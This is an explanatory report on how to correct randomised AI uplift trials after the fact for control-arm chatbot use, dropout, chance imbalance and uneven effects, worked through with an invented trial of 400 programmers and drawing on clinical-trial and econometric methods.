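# Correcting AI uplift trials after the fact: non-compliance, dropout, imbalance and uneven effects

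## What an uplift trial estimates and what can break it

An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomised, that measures how access to an AI system changes human performance. In a randomised study, researchers assign participants at random to groups called arms. One arm gets the AI system and the other, the control arm, does not. Both arms do the same tasks, and the researchers compare the results. AI developers and governments use these studies to learn what a system lets people do, such as write software or attempt dangerous laboratory work. Automated tests of the model alone cannot show this because they do not include a human user.

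Uplift trials often depart from their plan. Some control participants use AI anyway, some people with access ignore it, and some quit halfway. The benefit may also be large for novices and zero for experts. Statisticians can address each of these problems after a trial has ended, mostly with methods from medicine and economics. Each method works only if some assumption about the participants holds, and there are kinds of damage that none of the methods can correct.

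Effect sizes vary widely from trial to trial. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, randomly assigned AI access among 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany and found gains of 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond the apprentices' training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. In the AI arm, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found a negative effect at a large US university, where students with access to an AI tutor received lower final grades than those without it.

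So "uplift" describes the kind of study and doesn't imply a particular result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) notes other uses of the word. The UK's AI Safety Institute used it in connection with harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between model versions, with no human performance involved.

### Two outcomes per person, one of them visible

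A programmer given a task would either solve it or fail if assigned to the AI arm, and would also either solve it or fail if assigned to the control arm. Statisticians call these two results potential outcomes. They write Y(1) for the result in the AI arm and Y(0) for the result in the control arm, each equal to 1 if the programmer solves the task and 0 if not. The effect of access on this person is Y(1) − Y(0), which can be 1, 0 or −1. Nobody can observe this effect, because the programmer ends up in only one arm. The statistician Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", as Athey and Imbens (2016) note in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*.

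A trial aims instead at the average over all N participants:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\bigr)$$

This average is an estimand, the exact quantity a trial is meant to estimate. An estimand specifies whose outcome is measured, which two conditions are compared, and how dropout and rule-breaking are handled. The last part owes much to drug trials. ICH, the international council that harmonises guidelines for medicines, built a 2019 addendum on trial statistics around the term. In the version published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, the description of an estimand must take account of events such as participants stopping their assigned treatment or taking another one. A control participant opening a chatbot is the same kind of event.

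Random assignment lets a trial estimate τ even though half the numbers in the formula are missing. The AI arm is a random draw from all the participants, so its success rate equals, on average over all possible draws, the rate everyone would have had with access. In the same way, the control arm's success rate equals, on average, the rate everyone would have had without access. The difference between the two arms' rates therefore equals τ on average, though the estimate from any single draw can be too high or too low.

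A simulation in Ding's textbook, *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), shows how much random assignment matters. Ding generated 500 imaginary patients for whom a treatment is harmful on average, with a mean effect of about −0.5. A "perfect doctor", who knows each patient's response in advance and treats only those who will not be harmed, produces a difference between treated and untreated patients of about +2.17. A doctor who flips a coin gets −0.55. People who choose whether to use AI resemble the perfect doctor to some degree, because those who expect it to help are more likely to use it. Comparing users with non-users can therefore mislead, however large the sample. The same problem arises within a randomised trial if an analyst groups participants by what they did instead of by the arm they were assigned to.

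### A trial of 400 programmers

Every correction in this report uses the same invented trial of 400 programmers, half of them novices and half experts. A lottery assigns 200 to the AI arm and 200 to the control arm. Each programmer attempts one task and either solves it or doesn't. In the AI arm, 120 people solve it (60%), compared with 100 in the control arm (50%).

The 10-percentage-point difference estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference in outcomes between the arms as assigned, regardless of what participants then did. Someone assigned to the AI arm who never opened the tool still counts in that arm.

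The standard error measures how far chance in the random assignment would typically move the 10-point estimate. The variance of a success rate p among n people is p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.6 × 0.4/200 = 0.00120 for the AI arm and 0.5 × 0.5/200 = 0.00125 for the controls. These add up to 0.00245, and the square root gives a standard error of about 0.0495, or 4.95 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.3 to 19.7 points, so it barely excludes zero and includes anything from a trivial benefit to a very large one. Athey and Imbens show that this calculation, if anything, slightly overstates the uncertainty. The exact variance subtracts a term for how much the effect differs between people, which can't be estimated directly because nobody sees both outcomes for one person.

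For the same reason, we can't tell from the 10-point difference who gained. Success rates of 60% with access and 50% without could mean that access turned failure into success for 10 programmers in every 100 and harmed nobody, or that it helped 30 and made 20 fail who would otherwise have succeeded.

Whether to believe the 10 points, and for what purpose, depends on several kinds of validity, a scheme that goes back to the psychologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. Internal validity concerns the 400 people themselves: did access to AI cause the difference between the arms? External validity concerns everybody else, and whether the effect would carry over to other programmers, other tasks or next year's model. Construct validity is about meaning. If the task was a short puzzle, a gain on it may say little about software engineering, even if AI access undoubtedly caused the gain. (Gipiškis and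 colleagues add a fourth kind from the same scheme, statistical conclusion validity, which covers whether the numbers are precise enough to support the claim.)

Random assignment protects only internal validity. Participants have to consent, and as Athey and Imbens note, those who agree to take part may not resemble those who refuse. AI has made this problem worse. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more software developers turned down their experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Analysis after the fact mainly helps with internal validity and can improve external validity slightly. It can do almost nothing for construct validity, because reweighting participants cannot make performance on a puzzle measure performance on a month of engineering.

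### What has to hold

The difference between the arms estimates the average effect of access to AI only if four assumptions hold. Interpreting it as the effect of *using* AI requires a fifth. All five are old assumptions, but AI makes them harder to meet in ways particular to it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from people who run uplift studies.

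An uplift trial depends on random assignment, which means that chance, not the participants or the staff, decides who gets access to the AI. Random assignment can still produce uneven groups, and prior skill with AI is one of the characteristics that matter most in an uplift study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of a pre-release model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, designed to give its three groups roughly equal shares of people at every level of experience with language models. Paskov and colleagues class uneven AI skill as a possible confounder, meaning a hidden cause that distorts the comparison. That seems too strong for a properly randomised trial, where the unevenness arises by chance and the standard error already allows for it. Adjusting for covariates, which are characteristics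 measured before assignment, removes part of it. The problem is worse if staff overrode the random assignment, because adjustment then corrects only for what somebody thought to measure.

"Access to AI" must also mean the same thing throughout the trial. Unlike a pill, a hosted model can change overnight, and the provider may not tell anyone. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had seen nominally the same model start refusing many more requests. If an update reaches the whole AI arm at once, the comparison between arms can stay sound, but the estimand becomes the effect of a changing product over those weeks. If it reaches only some participants, the arm no longer receives a single treatment. An analyst can estimate effects separately by date or version if someone logged them.

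Then there are spillovers, where one participant's assignment affects another's outcome. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of an employee with access who passes AI-written templates to colleagues without it. The controls then do better than they would have in a world without the tool, and the measured effect shrinks. The conceptual damage goes further than that. Without spillovers each programmer has two potential outcomes. With them, a programmer's result could depend on the whole list of who got access, and for 400 people there are 2 to the power of 400 such lists. The average effect as defined above is then undefined, a point made in *Central limit theorems via Stein's method for randomized experiments under interference* (2018). Analysts who know which participants were in contact can sometimes estimate effects at different levels of exposure. Assigning whole teams together does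 more, but that is a matter of design. (Textbooks bundle the requirements of a single version and no spillovers under the name "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA.)

The trial also needs everyone's outcome. Attrition, the loss of outcome data after randomisation, does little harm if people leave for reasons unrelated to the task or the arm. In an uplift study they may well leave because of both, as when someone used to working with AI is assigned to the control arm, finds the task tedious and quits. If weaker control participants drop out, the remaining control arm is more skilled, which shrinks the apparent effect of AI. Gipiškis and colleagues describe this case but conclude that it inflates the effect. Suppose 20 of the 200 controls in the invented example quit, all of whom would have failed. The control arm's success rate rises from 100 in 200 to 100 in 180, or 55.6%, and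 the apparent effect falls from 10 points to 4.4. If measured characteristics explain who left, weighting the remaining participants can correct the bias. Otherwise, the analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest effects that the missing results allow.

The intention-to-treat effect is valid even if participants don't follow the rules of their arm. It measures what offering access did in a world where the controls could find AI elsewhere. But many readers want the effect of using AI, and to read the result that way, the AI arm has to use the system and the control arm has to stay off it. This problem is milder in drug trials, because control patients can seldom get the experimental drug, while anyone with a browser can open a capable chatbot. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the control arm's laptops and on the laboratory network, but 4 of the 76 controls still reported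 occasionally using AI tools for help with the study. Online trials have far fewer ways to stop people. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) removed 26 of its 1,045 recruits because they admitted to using AI assistance to complete the experiment, but a rule like that misses anyone who doesn't admit it. The usual correction estimates the effect of use among compliers, the people who would use AI if assigned to it and would not otherwise.

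### What practitioners say analysis can do

Paskov and colleagues, several of them at RAND, a US research organisation, approached 53 people who had experience with uplift studies of language models. They interviewed 16 in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two researchers independently coded every transcript, and the team grouped the material into nine challenges and nine solutions. RAND published the study as a working paper in March 2026, and a revised version followed in May.

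The interviews covered 16 distinct studies, 15 of them randomised trials with at least one AI arm and one control arm. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies. The table lists the nine challenges, the kinds of validity Paskov and colleagues think each one threatens, and whether their remedies include post-hoc analysis (analysis after the trial).

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Validity at risk | Post-hoc analysis a remedy? |
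|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tasks cover only some of the routes a real user or attacker could take | Construct | No |
| Control conditions | Ordinary software now contains AI, so "without AI" is hard to define | Construct | No |
| Recruitment | Students stand in for lawyers or attackers | External | Yes |
| AI literacy | Skill with AI differs between people and grows over time | Internal, external | Yes |
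| Intervention fidelity | The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Yes |
| Interference | Participants share AI's benefits across arms, or controls use AI | Internal | Yes |
| Expectancy effects | Participants know whether they have AI and behave accordingly | Internal, external | Yes |
| Documentation | Commercial or security secrecy hides how the study ran | External | No |
| Interpretation | Readers apply one result to later models and other users | External | Yes |

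Only intervention fidelity got the top rating for being specific to language models. The other eight have precedents in older trials, but Paskov and colleagues judge the standard safeguards inadequate for control conditions, AI literacy, interference and expectancy.

The six "yes" entries in the table's last column look generous. For recruitment, for example, an analyst can reweight a sample that has too many novices, but cannot recover data on attackers who never enrolled. Paskov and colleagues are more careful in the text, where they write that analysis after the trial can help diagnose broken assumptions and in some cases adjust for them, by estimating how effects differ between people, correcting for non-compliance, or reweighting for imbalance and attrition. Several interviewees thought uplift studies were unusually well suited to this because the AI system logs what participants did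 with it, but they did not think such analysis could replace a sound design.

That is the judgement of a small group, 14 of them at US institutions and only one at an AI company, and an interview study cannot measure how much bias a correction removes. The interviews also barely cover the limits of small samples. The median study they covered had 110 participants. If the invented trial were that size, with the same 60% and 50%, the standard error would grow to about 9.4 points and the interval would run from roughly −8.5 to 28.5. It would be hard to detect any effect in such a trial even before the first correction, and most corrections for non-compliance or dropout widen the interval further.

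Paskov and colleagues cover post-hoc analysis in one paragraph and give no formula, worked example or list of assumptions for any technique they name. Those have to come from medical statistics and econometrics, and the example of the 400 programmers is enough to show how each calculation works.

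## Stating the question and auditing the data first

Before correcting anything, an analyst with the data from the 400 programmers has to decide which effect the trial should estimate, given that some people broke the rules or left. The analyst then counts these people in each arm and checks how they differ from the rest. Choosing the question first is safest, because an analyst who has already seen the results can pick the question whose answer they prefer.

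### Five ways to handle a broken rule

ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) uses the term "intercurrent event" for something that happens after treatment starts and changes what the outcome means or whether it exists. Examples are a control participant using a forbidden chatbot and a participant in the AI arm ignoring the AI. When a programmer ignores the AI but hands in the task, the analyst has an outcome and must decide how to treat it. Leaving the study is a separate, missing-data problem, because a programmer who walks out has no outcome.

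ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events, and each defines a different quantity to estimate from the same data. Suppose 40 of the 200 controls used a chatbot, and 28 of those 40 solved the task. Of the other 160 controls, 72 solved it, for a total of 100 in the control arm.

The *treatment policy* strategy counts participants' outcomes whether or not they used a chatbot, so the estimate is the intention-to-treat effect of 10 points. It estimates what an employer would gain by providing the system when some staff will use a chatbot anyway. ICH recommends also reporting how common the event, here chatbot use, was in each arm.

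Under a *hypothetical* strategy, the analyst estimates what would have happened if the 40 had not used a chatbot. This is closer to what a safety evaluator wants to know, but nobody observed it. The control rate would have been 36% (72 in 200) if none of the 40 could have solved the task alone, and 56% (112 in 200) if all of them could. The data alone therefore put the effect between 4 and 24 points, and narrowing that range takes assumptions. The analyst also has to specify whether the imagined world has no chatbots or has chatbots that this person doesn't use, because people might prepare for the task differently in each.

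A *composite* strategy makes the event part of the outcome. If success for a control means solving the task without forbidden help, the 28 solutions no longer count, so the control rate falls to 36% and the difference rises to 24 points. That difference is a poor measure of uplift because it depends on how often controls cheat as well as how much AI improves performance. The composite strategy works better for quitting, since a programmer who gives up because the task is too hard has failed it.

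The *while on treatment* strategy uses only results from before the event. In a trial with one task a week, a control's results would count until the first week they used a chatbot. With a single task, there may be no earlier results to use. ICH urges particular care when the event is more common in one arm. Controls who struggle may turn to a chatbot early, leaving mostly stronger controls in the later weeks.

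Finally, a *principal stratum* strategy changes the group of people for whom the trial estimates an effect. That group might be only the people who would stay off chatbots if assigned to the control arm. The 160 rule-abiding controls belong to it, but nobody can tell which of the 200 people in the AI arm do, because they weren't assigned to the control arm. ICH therefore distinguishes a stratum, defined by what people would do under each assignment, from a subset selected by what they did. Dropping the 40 rule-breakers leaves only a subset of the controls, so the analysis would compare 160 selected controls with an unselected AI arm.

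An analyst can use different strategies for different problems. For a safety study, one reasonable choice is a hypothetical strategy for forbidden AI use, a treatment policy strategy for people who ignored the AI, and a composite strategy for those who gave up. ICH guidance recommends making these choices before designing the trial. If the protocol doesn't specify them, the next best option is to write them down before looking at outcomes by arm.

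### Counting people by arm

The audit starts by counting the people in each arm at each stage. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a flow diagram in the style of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, and definitions of words like "enrolled" and "completed". In the original example, all 400 programmers finished. The next table shows a version in which some leave, assuming the lottery put 100 novices and 100 experts in each arm.

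| Stage | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 200 (100 novices) | 200 (100 novices) |
| Started the task | 190 (100 novices) | 190 (90 novices) |
| Finished | 160 (100 novices) | 160 (60 novices) |
| Analysed | 160 (100 novices) | 160 (60 novices) |

The stage at which people leave can suggest why they left. Those who never start may be reacting to their assignment, while those who stop halfway may be reacting to the task. Exit notes help too, but ICH points out that a vague entry such as "loss to follow-up" may mean that the treatment wasn't working, which calls for a different strategy. Any drop between "finished" and "analysed" comes from the researchers' own exclusions, and needs a count and a reason for each arm. If they removed people for suspected AI use, for instance, every removal will probably be in the control arm.

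### Who really used AI

Actual AI use is harder to count. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, summarise interviews with people who had run uplift studies. They warn that control participants may use commercial chatbots "after hours", whether to earn a performance bonus, through carelessness or because the instructions were unclear. Many interviewees said that the AI arm often uses the system less than researchers expect. Some participants may not know, for example, that they can upload a photo of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. A few interviewees worried instead that participants rely on the AI and forget they can also search the web.

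No single record captures all of this. Chat logs from the study's own system show who in the AI arm typed what and when. They don't cover controls or AI-arm members who used their own chatbot instead, and they don't show whether anyone read the answers. Screen recordings and network records cover both arms, but only on devices and networks the researchers control, so they miss a phone used at home. In network records, a search page with an AI-written summary can also look like any other search. Keystroke records show pasted text, but a retyped answer looks the same as one the participant thought of.

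Exit surveys can cover AI use on a phone at home, if participants remember it and tell the truth. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested an amnesty period after the study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. A list experiment also makes admission safer, by asking participants how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Only some participants' lists include the sensitive statement, in this case that they used AI. The difference in average counts between the two versions can help estimate the share of an arm that used AI, but it cannot identify the users.

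Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared such answers with direct records. They surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform that recruits paid research participants. When asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. But among 408 weekly ChatGPT users who donated their chat histories, 68% had used it to help complete a study. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, so if the donors are typical of such users, at least 43% of all workers have used AI in this way, nearly four times the share who said so when asked directly. The donors may not be typical, and people forget what they did three years ago. Still, the gap is too large for an analyst to trust a trial's exit survey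 without checking it against other evidence.

Errors in measuring AI use carry over into the corrections. Suppose 160 of the 200 people in the AI arm and 40 of the 200 controls used AI. The compliance gap, the share using AI in the AI arm minus the share in the control arm, is 80% − 20% = 60 points. The usual correction divides the effect of assignment, here 10 points, by this gap, which gives 10/0.6, or 16.7 points. If only half of the 40 controls who used AI admit it, the measured gap is 70 points and the estimate falls to 14.3. If instead the study's logs miss 20 of the 160 users in the AI arm because they worked only in their own chatbots, the measured gap is 50 points and the estimate rises to 20. These errors do more damage to analyses that sort individuals into users and non-users, especially if people who solved the task with forbidden help hide it to keep a bonus.

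The analyst also has to decide how much use counts as compliance. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks, and advise tracking partial use as well. The cut-off matters less if the dataset includes how much each participant used the tool, because the analyst can then repeat the calculation with a different cut-off.

### How often people break the rule

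Published rates of forbidden AI use depend heavily on the task, the participants and the method of detection. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of people used a language model after researchers explicitly asked them not to. Software classifiers, behavioural signs and self-reports gave different rates. According to *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), the task was summarising text, which chatbots do very well, and blocking copy and paste cut use by about half.

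Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a short survey about drones and privacy to 250 people in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They detected AI use in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for online workers. They detected none among the 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid AI. That is encouraging, but zero cases in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model.

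The largest body of direct evidence is the chat histories donated to Sehgal and colleagues, which cover 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT helped with 1.0% of them, and the heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers usually didn't know whether a study allowed AI, so these figures don't measure rule-breaking. They found 60 assisted submissions with both an explicit ban on AI and a payment decision, and all 60 were paid.

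The 1% figure probably understates AI use in the control arm of an uplift trial. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT use, although most donors also used other AI services. They also found participants getting AI help more often in studies that took longer or paid more, and uplift trials can last weeks and offer bonuses. Researchers choose uplift tasks because AI might help with them, so these tasks are more like summarising than like answering a survey about drones. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, blocking chatbots did not stop all AI use by controls.

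Researchers' impressions are a weak guide to whether participants used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from online workers had noticed AI-written answers, mostly from the writing style. Of those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, which suggests that less experienced researchers had missed some.

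### Testing whether dropout distorts the comparison

The flow table shows that both arms lost 20% of their people, but those who left one arm may have differed from those who left the other. Many analysts would not check for this. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, reviewed 96 field experiments in economics. Among those missing at least 1% of outcomes, 79% compared dropout rates between arms, but only 61% checked whether the people who stayed, or those who left, were similar across arms at the start.

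The estimate can be biased even when dropout rates are equal, because different people may leave each arm. In the table, the AI arm lost 40 experts, who perhaps found the tool a nuisance, while the control arm lost 40 novices, who perhaps gave up without it. Suppose novices solve the task 30% of the time without AI and 50% with it, while experts solve it 70% of the time either way. With everyone present, the success rates are 50% in the control arm and 60% in the AI arm, as before. Among those who finished, 50 novices and 42 experts in the AI arm solved the task, or 92 of 160 (57.5%). In the control arm, 18 novices and 70 experts solved it, or 88 of 160 (55%). The apparent effect therefore falls from 10 percentage points to 2.5.

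Ghanem and colleagues explain this by sorting people into four types: those who would stay in either arm, those who would leave either, those who would stay only with the treatment and those who would stay only without it. Dropout rates match whenever the last two types are equally common, even if the people in those two groups are very different. Unequal rates can be harmless. For example, if a scheduling conflict unrelated to skill keeps some controls away, the remaining controls still represent the whole control group.

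A better test compares the outcome as measured before the trial, which here would be a pretest score, across four groups: stayers and leavers in each arm. If stayers match across arms and leavers do too, there is no sign that dropout has biased the comparison among stayers. For the result to apply to everyone randomised, all four groups should match.

The evaluation of Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep children in school, shows the difference. Among children who stayed in the study, about 88% of the treatment group and 87% of the control group were enrolled in school before the programme began. Among children who later dropped out of the study, the figures were 62% and 61%. The treatment and control groups were therefore similar in both cases, but the children who dropped out had much lower enrolment to begin with. The estimated gain of 4.6 percentage points in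 enrolment is credible for children like those who stayed, but may not hold for those who dropped out.

Passing the test doesn't prove that dropout did no harm, because a pretest can only reveal differences that affected pretest scores. Skill with AI, for example, has little bearing on a pretest taken without AI, yet it may affect who succeeds in the AI arm and who gives up. An uplift trial should include AI skill in the comparison, along with the few other characteristics most likely to affect the outcome. Testing every available characteristic makes false alarms more likely. Many of the experiments Ghanem and colleagues reviewed tested 17 variables on average with no correction for multiple tests. With 17 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 58%.

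In a small trial, a non-significant balance test is weak evidence that the arms are balanced. Among the finishers in the flow table, 62.5% of the AI arm and 37.5% of the controls are novices, and with 160 people per arm any standard test would detect that difference. In a trial of 110 people with the same pattern of dropout, 44 would finish in each arm, and a test at the 5% level would miss the 25-point difference about one time in three. A difference half that size would still shrink the apparent effect from 10 points to about 6, and the test would miss it nearly four times in five. Reporting the difference with its confidence interval is more informative, because the interval shows how large an imbalance is compatible with the data.

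### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Many controls used AI | Contamination shrinks the difference between arms | Keep the intention-to-treat effect and also estimate the effect among compliers |
| Logs show little use in the AI arm | People ignored the AI, lacked training or used another chatbot | Ask about other tools, then estimate the effect among compliers |
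| Surveys and device records disagree | One of them misses or miscounts AI use | Repeat the correction with a low and a high estimate of use |
| Dropout rates differ between arms | Assignment may have driven people out | Compare pretest scores of stayers and leavers in each arm |
| Stayers differ between arms | Different kinds of people left each arm | Reweight on measured characteristics, then calculate bounds |
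| Stayers match across arms but differ from leavers | The result may hold only for people who stay | Say so, or reweight towards everyone randomised |
| Arms differ at baseline before anyone leaves | Chance, or staff who overrode the lottery | Check the assignment records; if chance, adjust for covariates |
| Exclusions fall mainly in one arm | The researchers' own rule selects people | Restore the excluded people and compare the results |
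| A small trial passes every test | The tests may have too little data to find anything | Report intervals for the differences and calculate bounds anyway |

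## Adjusting for chance differences between the arms

An audit may find that the arms differed before anyone broke a rule or dropped out. Suppose the lottery for the 400 programmers puts 110 novices and 90 experts in the AI arm, and 90 novices and 110 experts in the control arm. Success rates are the same as in the dropout example, where AI helps only the novices.

| | AI arm | Control arm | Difference |
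|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 55 of 110 (50%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 20 points |
| Experts | 63 of 90 (70%) | 77 of 110 (70%) | 0 points |
| Everyone | 118 of 200 (59%) | 104 of 200 (52%) | 7 points |

The average effect across all 400 people is 10 points, but the raw difference between the arms is 7, because the AI arm has more people who find the task hard.

### Bad luck and bias

Random assignment produces a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. The extra novices are equally likely to land in either arm, so the errors would cancel over many repetitions of the trial. For this reason, Morris, Walker and colleagues (2022) say in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* that chance imbalance is not confounding. It only makes the estimate less precise, and it shrinks as trials grow. The share of novices in an arm typically differs from 50% by about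 4.8 percentage points in a trial of 110 people and about 2.5 points in a trial of 400.

Bias from a broken lottery doesn't cancel out or shrink as a trial grows. If staff give the tool to whoever seems keenest, a trial of 40,000 people will be as biased as a trial of 400. Dropout that depends on the arm causes the same kind of bias. Adjustment removes this bias only if none of it comes from unmeasured differences between the arms. Adjustment after a fair lottery doesn't need that assumption.

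Still, an analyst who sees 110 novices in one arm knows which arm chance favored. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, remarks that it is hardly reassuring that the raw difference is right on average over all the lotteries that might have happened. Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu (2012), in *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, give a formula for the expected error once the split is known. The share of novices is 5 points too high in the AI arm and 5 points too low in the control arm, which adds 0.05 × 50% + 0.05 × 30% = 4 points to the difference. The share of experts is 5 points too low in the AI arm and 5 points too high in the control arm, which subtracts 0.05 × 70% + 0.05 × 70% = 7 points. So although the raw difference is unbiased over all lotteries, it is on average 3 points too low in lotteries that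 split like this one.

### Post-stratification

The simplest remedy is to compare novices with novices and experts with experts, then average the two differences according to each group's share of the whole trial. This is post-stratification. For groups k containing n_k of the n participants, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_{ps} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\bigl(\bar Y_{1k} - \bar Y_{0k}\bigr)$$

where the two means are the group's success rates in the AI arm and the control arm. Here it gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points.

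Adjustment reduces the standard error from 4.96 to 4.70 points, about the same reduction as recruiting 11% more participants would give. The 95% interval is −2.7 to 16.7 points before adjustment and 0.8 to 19.2 points after. The adjusted interval excludes zero mostly because the estimate rose, and only slightly because the interval narrowed.

Adjustment adds more precision when the covariates predict the outcome better. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Propensity score weighting for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials*, show that in a large trial with equal arms, adjustment reduces the variance of the estimated effect by the share of outcome variation that the covariates explain within the arms. Expertise explains only about 9% here. A pretest that explained half would halve the variance, as would doubling the number of participants. Such covariates are rare. Lin cites a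 review of eight social experiments in which covariates explained more than 30% only when they included an earlier measurement of the outcome, and then only for standardised test scores or medical costs. In an uplift trial, the nearest equivalent is a short task of the same kind, done without AI before the lottery.

Using finer groups helps only up to a point. Miratrix and colleagues simulated a trial of 200 people and split a predictive continuous covariate into increasing numbers of groups. Five groups worked best, and with many more the variance rose again. When they split a covariate unrelated to the outcome into groups of about ten people, post-stratification was about 15% worse than no adjustment, however large the trial. If everyone in a group ends up in the same arm, the post-stratified estimate can't be calculated.

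### Regression and Freedman's objection

With several covariates, or a continuous one such as years of experience, the groups soon become too small. Regression avoids this by assuming a simple relationship between covariate and outcome. Lin illustrates the method with a botanical study from 1937. Measuring a leaf's area took longer than weighing it, so the researcher weighed every leaf on a plant but measured the area of only a few. If the measured leaves were lighter than average, their mean area was probably too low an estimate for the whole plant, and the researcher could use the relationship between weight and area to work out how much to raise the estimate.

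An arm of a trial is like the measured leaves. The analyst knows how people do with AI only for the 200 in the AI arm, but knows the expertise of all 400. The regression is

$$Y_i = \alpha + \tau T_i + \beta(x_i - \bar x) + \gamma T_i(x_i - \bar x)$$

where T is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, x is 1 for novices and 0 for experts, and x̄ is the share of novices in the whole trial. The last term, the interaction, lets expertise matter more in one arm than in the other. Being a novice costs 20 points with AI and 40 without. The AI arm has 5 points too many novices, so its success rate rises by 1 point, from 59% to 60%. The control arm has 5 points too few, so its rate falls by 2, from 52% to 50%. The difference is again 10, and with covariates that only sort people into groups, this regression always matches post-stratification.

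In *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (2008) and a companion paper, Freedman criticized the routine use of regression to analyze experiments. Random assignment doesn't make the regression model true, and he showed that when the model is false, adjustment can make the estimate less precise, the usual standard error can be wrong, and the estimate is slightly biased in small samples.

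Lin accepts the theorems but finds the problems minor or easy to fix in large trials. With a full set of interactions, adjustment cannot reduce large-sample precision, even if the true relationship is far from linear. A "robust" standard error, which doesn't rely on the model being right, solves the second problem. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias hardly matters in a large trial.

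The interactions matter most when the arms are unequal. Suppose 300 programmers get AI and 100 don't, and the lottery puts 160 novices in the AI arm and 40 in the control arm. The raw difference is 5.3 points. Regression with the interaction gives 10, but regression without it gives 8.6, because it applies one slope to both arms and takes that slope mostly from the larger arm. With equal arms, the errors cancel. In the original example, a single slope moves each arm by 1.5 points instead of 1 and 2, and the total is still 3. Lin also simulated a harder case, with 750 of 1,000 people in one arm and a covariate that mainly predicts who benefits. Regression without interactions nearly doubled the typical error, from 0.093 to 0.171, while regression with them cut it to 0.080.

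Many analysts use logistic regression when the outcome is either success or failure. Its treatment coefficient describes an odds ratio, which can change when covariates enter the model even if the arms are perfectly balanced. Morris and colleagues give an example in which the odds ratio is 9 in each of two groups but 5.4 when the groups are combined. To express the effect in percentage points, the analyst can use standardisation, in which the fitted model is used to predict every participant's chance of success with AI and without it, and the average without AI is subtracted from the average with it.

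### Weighting

Weighting changes how much each person counts and leaves the outcomes as they are. A propensity score is the probability of being in the AI arm given a person's covariates. In this trial it was 50% for everyone, so weighting by it would change nothing. But by chance, 55% of novices and 45% of experts were assigned to the AI arm, and weights based on these estimated probabilities remove that imbalance.

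An inverse probability weight is 1 divided by the estimated probability of being in the arm the person ended up in. An overlap weight is the estimated probability of being in the other arm. Entropy balancing finds the weights closest to equal that make each arm's covariate averages match those of the whole trial, without estimating these probabilities.

| Weights | AI novice | AI expert | Control novice | Control expert |
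|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability | 1.82 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.82 |
| Overlap | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Entropy balancing | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

Within each arm, all three give experts and novices weights in the same ratio. Novices then make up half of each weighted arm, and the success rates become 60% and 50%, so the estimate is 10 points.

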